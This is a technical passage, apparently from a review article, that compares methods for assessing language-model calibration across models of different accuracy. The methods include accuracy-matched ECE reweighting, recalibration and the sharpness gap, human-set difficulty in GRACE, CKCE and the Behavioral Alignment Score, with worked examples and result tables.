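They tested eight pairs of models on five question sets. In three pairs, the models differ in size: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The other five pairs each compare one model with more and less reasoning, using three sizes of Qwen3 and both sizes of GPT-OSS. FreshQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, while GPQA Diamond, LiveBench and MMLU-Pro test reasoning. They measured confidence by a stated percentage, by P(True) or by agreement among ten answers. The correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE comes from the 40 combinations of pair and question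 set.

The table shows four of their comparisons. Each cell gives the result for the less accurate model first.

| Comparison | Accuracy (%) | Raw ECE | Reweighted | Shared outcomes | Shared candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B / 72B, TriviaQA, stated | 41.4 / 71.7 | 0.328 / 0.206 | 0.328 / 0.400 | 0.270 / 0.276 | 0.284 / 0.186 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / 70B, TriviaQA, P(True) | 59.9 / 79.1 | 0.250 / 0.156 | 0.250 / 0.298 | 0.144 / 0.179 | 0.191 / 0.159 |
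| Qwen3-32B without / with reasoning, LiveBench, stated | 47.0 / 85.5 | 0.445 / 0.117 | 0.445 / 0.431 | 0.173 / 0.181 | 0.278 / 0.278 |
| Llama 3.1 8B / 70B, LiveBench, stated | 9.5 / 22.5 | 0.730 / 0.538 | 0.730 / 0.603 | 0.739 / 0.625 | 0.668 / 0.478 |

Reasoning lowers Qwen3-32B's raw ECE on LiveBench by 33 points. After reweighting, the difference is about 1 point, and on questions with shared outcomes it is slightly negative. The larger Llama model keeps a clear advantage on LiveBench under all three procedures. Accuracy therefore accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit of reasoning in Qwen3-32B, but only part of the larger Llama model's advantage.

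The matched ranking reversed the raw one in 265 of 720 comparisons, counting both ECE and the Brier score. For the pairs that differ in size, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53% depending on the score, the procedure and the source of confidence. For the reasoning pairs, it reached 65%. The next table gives the rates for all eight pairs, with factual question sets first in each cell and reasoning sets second.

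| Source of confidence | Reweighted (%) | Shared outcomes (%) | Shared candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 43.8 / 58.3 | 50.0 / 62.5 | 18.8 / 33.3 |
| P(True) | 37.5 / 54.2 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 50.0 / 20.8 |
| Agreement | 6.2 / 41.7 | 18.8 / 41.7 | 56.2 / 41.7 |

Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 0.1. Above that, the rate was higher but did not keep rising with the difference. We should expect this, because a small difference in accuracy can't change the scores much, and once the difference is large enough to mostly determine the raw ranking, increasing it further doesn't change that ranking.

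In 79.2% of cases, reweighting and shared outcomes agreed on whether the raw ECE ranking reversed. But they would agree about 52% of the time even if they were unrelated, because the table shows that reweighting reversed about 43% of the rankings and shared outcomes about 38%.

Many of the reversals are also uncertain, because any change of sign counts, however small. Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, and 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95% of the samples. In a stricter test, they required the 95% intervals for the raw and matched differences to lie on opposite sides of zero. At least one procedure reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations of pair, question set and confidence source, but only 31 combinations passed the stricter test. For the Brier score, the numbers were 84 and 45.

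Loss of data is a smaller concern. The shared-outcome procedure kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%. Reweighting usually reduced precision only slightly, though in the worst case the effective sample size was only 14% of the actual number of answers.

Another problem with the published results for GPT-OSS by size is that the two models' scores after matching are identical to those in the comparisons by reasoning effort, where the researchers had matched each model to its own low-effort version. On TriviaQA, the two models therefore have accuracies of about 0.52 and 0.75 instead of a common 0.60. If the reversal counts use these scores, one of the eight pairs was not compared at equal accuracy.

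Reversals also occur when answers can earn partial credit. Yang and colleagues compared the two Qwen2.5 models on 500 prompts with several instructions each, graded by the share of instructions followed, and on 500 programming problems, graded by the share of tests passed. The larger model's raw ECE was lower by 5.8 points on the prompts and 8.0 points on the programming problems. After reweighting, the smaller model's ECE was lower by 3.1 and 8.5 points, respectively.

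### When reweighting misleads

Reweighting can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly miscalibrated. Suppose a large model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, then gives 50 more a confidence of 0.5 and gets 25 right. Its accuracy is 0.70 and its ECE is 0. To match a smaller model with an accuracy of 0.40, we count each right answer about 0.57 times and each wrong one twice. Weighted accuracy falls to 0.72 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, and ECE rises to 0.24.

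If the smaller model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is 0.10. The ranking then reverses in its favour, even though it is overconfident and its confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The shared-outcome procedure can produce the same error. Suppose the smaller model is right on 30 of the 45 questions that the large model got right with 0.9 confidence, on 10 of the 25 that it got right with 0.5 confidence, and wrong on the rest. The models then share an outcome on 70 questions, where the large model has an ECE of 0.13 and the smaller one has an ECE of 0.07. Both procedures select or weight answers by whether they were right, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

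Yang and colleagues state that reweighting assumes the distribution of confidence is comparable at both levels of accuracy, among right answers and separately among wrong ones. This would hold if a model lost accuracy in a way that resembled deleting right answers at random. It fails if harder questions also lower the model's confidence, as they should when a model is well calibrated.

The LifeEval results suggest that the assumption holds better for some models than for others. Reweighting might predict Claude Haiku 3's behaviour well, because the model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. It would overestimate the reasoning models' overconfidence at lower accuracy, because their confidence did change with difficulty.

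Reweighting assumes that the more accurate model's confidence on right answers, and on wrong ones, would be distributed the same way if its accuracy were lower. A researcher can check this by finding questions that people or other models find harder, and on which the model's accuracy is as low as the other model's. If both distributions are the same on these questions as on the original ones, reweighting is reasonable.

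The choice of target accuracy also matters. Yang and colleagues lower the more accurate model's accuracy to match the less accurate model's, but the same formula can instead raise the lower accuracy to match the higher. The table applies the formula to the unfamiliar domain in both directions.

| Target accuracy | ECE of X | ECE of Y | ECE of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

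X is best at the lower target and worst at the higher one. A low target gives more weight to mistakes, so it tends to favour models with low confidence. Z is better than Y at both targets, so the reversal between those two is more convincing than any conclusion about X. Researchers using this method could report results at a range of targets to show where the ranking changes.

Reweighting also means that a model no longer gets the best score by stating its confidence honestly. In the large model example, the reweighted Brier score would be lowest if the model stated 0.72 where it is right 90% of the time and 0.22 where it is right half the time. A developer who tuned a model on this score would make its confidence worse for users.

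Yang and colleagues present ACE as a diagnostic framework rather than a replacement for raw scores. They recommend reading the procedures together and describe the case where two models differ only in accuracy as an illustration. On this reading, a reversal is a warning that the raw advantage depended on accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the other model's confidence is more trustworthy.

On TriviaQA, the larger Qwen2.5 model is right 72% of the time and the smaller one 41%. If both models are overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence is about 92% and 74% respectively, so a person who trusts the stated percentages is misled less by the larger model. Reweighting instead estimates how overconfident the larger model would be if it were wrong as often as the smaller one and otherwise behaved the same.

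### What remains after recalibration

Another approach removes the calibration error without changing accuracy. The researcher splits each domain's graded answers in half, uses one half to correct the model's confidence, and scores the other. In the unfamiliar domain, with enough answers, the correction would leave X's confidence at 0.4, move Y's from 0.9 to 0.8, and move Z's two values to 0.6 and 0.2.

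All three models then have an ECE close to 0, so we can compare them on how informative their confidence is. Resolution as a share of uncertainty is 0 for X and Y and 0.17 for Z. Z's confidence would therefore be the best at identifying mistakes if somebody first corrected it with graded answers from the same domain. Without such answers, a user has only Z's uncorrected confidence, which is 0.30 too high.

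The correction also needs a fair amount of data. Half of Z's 100 unfamiliar answers would give about 25 at each confidence level, and an accuracy of 0.6 estimated from 25 answers has a standard error of about 0.10.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024) set out the general theory for classifiers in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They call the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration the "sharpness gap". For the Brier score of right and wrong answers, this gap is uncertainty minus resolution. In the unfamiliar domain, it is 0.24 for X, 0.16 for Y and 0.20 for Z. Y's accuracy gives it an advantage on this measure, as it does on the Brier score, so a researcher has to compare the gap with uncertainty to assess confidence alone.

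They mainly argue that the common practice of reporting accuracy and ECE side by side is not enough. To show this, they measured an image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. The table compares this trick with temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single fitted number. The values are multiplied by 100.

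| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 21.95 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14 | 0.18 | 27.51 |

The constant has by far the best ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, so a reader who saw only those two columns would choose it. But it also raises the Brier score, which shows that the low ECE is misleading. The rise is hard to interpret exactly because the Brier score here covers every possible label, and the researchers had to spread the leftover probability evenly over the other labels. X's ECE of 0 in the unfamiliar domain is misleading in the same way.

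Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score, such as the Brier score, together with accuracy and calibration error. This reveals when a low expected calibration error (ECE) comes from uninformative confidence, though it does not correct for differences in accuracy between models. They found that several influential papers, including early studies of language models, had reported only accuracy and ECE or close variants of ECE.

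They also object to calculating the Brier score from the confidence in the chosen answer alone, since a model that is always wrong can then score well. A model that always picks a wrong option out of ten and gives it a probability of 0.11 scores 0.012 by this method, but about 0.90 when the score covers all ten options. Open questions have no list of options to score, so the practical safeguard is to report accuracy as well.

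### Difficulty set by people

Researchers can also compare confidence on questions of similar difficulty, as long as they don't use the tested models' answers to determine difficulty. Suppose a model answers easy questions with 0.95 confidence and gets 95% right, and answers hard ones with 0.8 confidence and gets 50% right. Its ECE is 0.06 in a domain where 80% of the questions are easy and 0.24 in one where 20% are. Comparing the domains at each difficulty level shows that the model has the same accuracy and confidence in both.

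*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig et al., 2025) uses human players to measure difficulty. Each of its 243 questions gives at least five sentences of clues, which all point to one answer and gradually get easier. In live competitions, 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct) could interrupt at any point to answer. A team risks a wrong answer if it interrupts too early and risks losing the question to its opponent if it waits, so its timing reveals how confident it is.

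The GPT-4 models interrupted with wrong answers far more often than the human teams, especially early in a question. The best quarter of the human teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct interruptions. Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated than these models, although less accurate.

Two features of the design may have put the models at a disadvantage. The question writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they wrote and were told to keep it from answering correctly until the last two sentences. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions in a similar way, but these writers also had to keep their questions answerable for people. The cut-offs for when the models should interrupt were also based on older, easier questions, so badly chosen cut-offs may have caused some of the early mistakes.

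The score that Sung and colleagues propose, CalScore, compares each model with the human teams:

CalScore = 1 − r(average over clues of (1 − h) × g × c)

Here c is the model's confidence after a clue, g is 1 if its guess is right and −1 if wrong, and h is the share of human interruptions so far that were correct. Rescaling by r makes the average run from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better. A confident mistake raises the score most when few people know the answer yet, because users are then least likely to notice it.

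CalScore does not equalise accuracy, and it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average g × c of 0.28 if it states 0.7 and 0.40 if it states 1, so it scores better by overstating its confidence. The human data are more useful than the score, because a researcher could use them to select history and science clues that the same share of teams could answer, then compare a model's ECE on the two sets. This would show whether the model is equally well calibrated in both subjects on questions that people find equally hard.

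Questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Sung and colleagues found that models did well when a clue stated a clear fact and badly when it gave an abstract description. A panel of other language models might match the tested model's difficulties more closely than people do, but the panel would share some of its weaknesses.

### Comparing models at the same confidence

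Two models can have different ECEs even if their answers are equally accurate at every confidence level, because one model may use some levels more often than the other does. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (Moskvichev and Sejdinovic, 2025) proposes the conditional kernel calibration error (CKCE), a measure that depends less on these frequencies.

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two predictions are. The method uses it to estimate from graded data how the outcome depends on the stated probabilities, drawing on the outcomes of similar predictions for each estimate. It then measures the squared distance between this relationship and the one that would hold if the stated probabilities were correct.

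They illustrate the idea with a model that states a probability of 0.3 for one kind of case and 0.6 for another, when the true probability is 0.5 for both. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1. ECE is close to 0.2 if nearly all cases are of the first kind and close to 0.1 if nearly all are of the second. The simplest version of CKCE adds the squared gaps without weights, so the result is the same for any mixture of the two.

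Reweighting keeps the distribution of confidence on right and wrong answers fixed and lets accuracy at each confidence level change. CKCE does the opposite, treating accuracy at each level as the stable property. When a model's overall accuracy changes, both can't stay fixed unless its confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly. The calibrated model with confidence values of 0.9 and 0.5 has a CKCE of 0 however often it uses each value. Changing how often it uses each value could not bring its accuracy down to 40%, since it is right half the time even on its less confident answers.

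Moskvichev and Sejdinovic tested whether CKCE ranks models consistently on small samples. They compared three image classifiers and a predictor that gave all ten classes equal probability, using 1,000 random samples of 500 images from the 10,000-image test set. CKCE ranked the four in the same order as on the full test set in 700 samples, while an earlier kernel measure failed to do so in nearly half. In a simulation that changed only the distribution of inputs, CKCE stayed roughly constant while ECE varied.

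The equal-probability predictor ranked first, although it is right only 10% of the time. CKCE, like ECE, can thus give a perfect score when confidence is useless. CKCE was also tested only on simulated data and images, so it is unclear how well it would work for language models. A measure that depends less on how often a model uses each confidence value gives more influence to the few answers with rarely used values.

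Accuracy at a given confidence can also vary between domains. Z's accuracy at 0.9 confidence differs greatly between the two domains, so no measure of its calibration in one would carry over to the other. CKCE can be used to compare how close two models' stated probabilities are to the truth across the values they use, with less weight on how often they use each value.

Measures of miscalibration can disagree. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) gives examples in which two related measures rank the same predictors in different orders.

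### Scoring the decision to answer or abstain

A person choosing between two models may want accuracy to count in the comparison. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) scores the decisions that a model's confidence would lead to. Its Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) starts from a user who accepts an answer if the model's confidence is at least a threshold t and otherwise abstains. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong, and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 0.8, a wrong answer loses 4 points, so accepting an answer beats abstaining on average only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right.

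BAS averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. An answer with confidence c then earns

- c if it is right
- c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

Wu and colleagues prove that stating the true probability gives the best expected score, but overstating and understating it are not penalized equally. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, its expected score is 0.34 at confidence 0.7, 0.29 at 0.5 and 0.21 at 0.9. Overstating the probability by 0.2 therefore lowers the expected score almost three times as much as understating it by 0.2.

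| Domain | BAS of X | BAS of Y | BAS of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.09 | 0.44 | −0.04 |

Z scores slightly higher than Y in the familiar domain, but in the unfamiliar domain it scores lower than a model that never answers. Y scores far higher than the others in the unfamiliar domain because it is right twice as often as they are. X is perfectly calibrated there but still scores only 0.09. Users can therefore use BAS to choose which model to rely on when abstaining is possible, but because it combines accuracy and confidence in one score, developers can't use it to determine which of the two needs work.

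Wu and colleagues used BAS to compare twelve models on competition mathematics, medical questions and SimpleQA. Larger and more accurate models tended to score higher, as expected, since BAS rewards accuracy. Some models with similar ECEs had very different BAS values because of a few extremely confident mistakes.

Because of that sensitivity, the ranking can depend on how a researcher handles stated confidences of 100%, which some models give often. A wrong answer scores about −3.6 at confidence 0.99, −5.9 at 0.999 and minus infinity at 1, so the researcher has to replace 1 with a lower value. If a model states 100% on every answer and is wrong on 5% of them, replacing 1 with 0.99 gives a BAS of 0.76, and replacing it with 0.999 gives 0.65.
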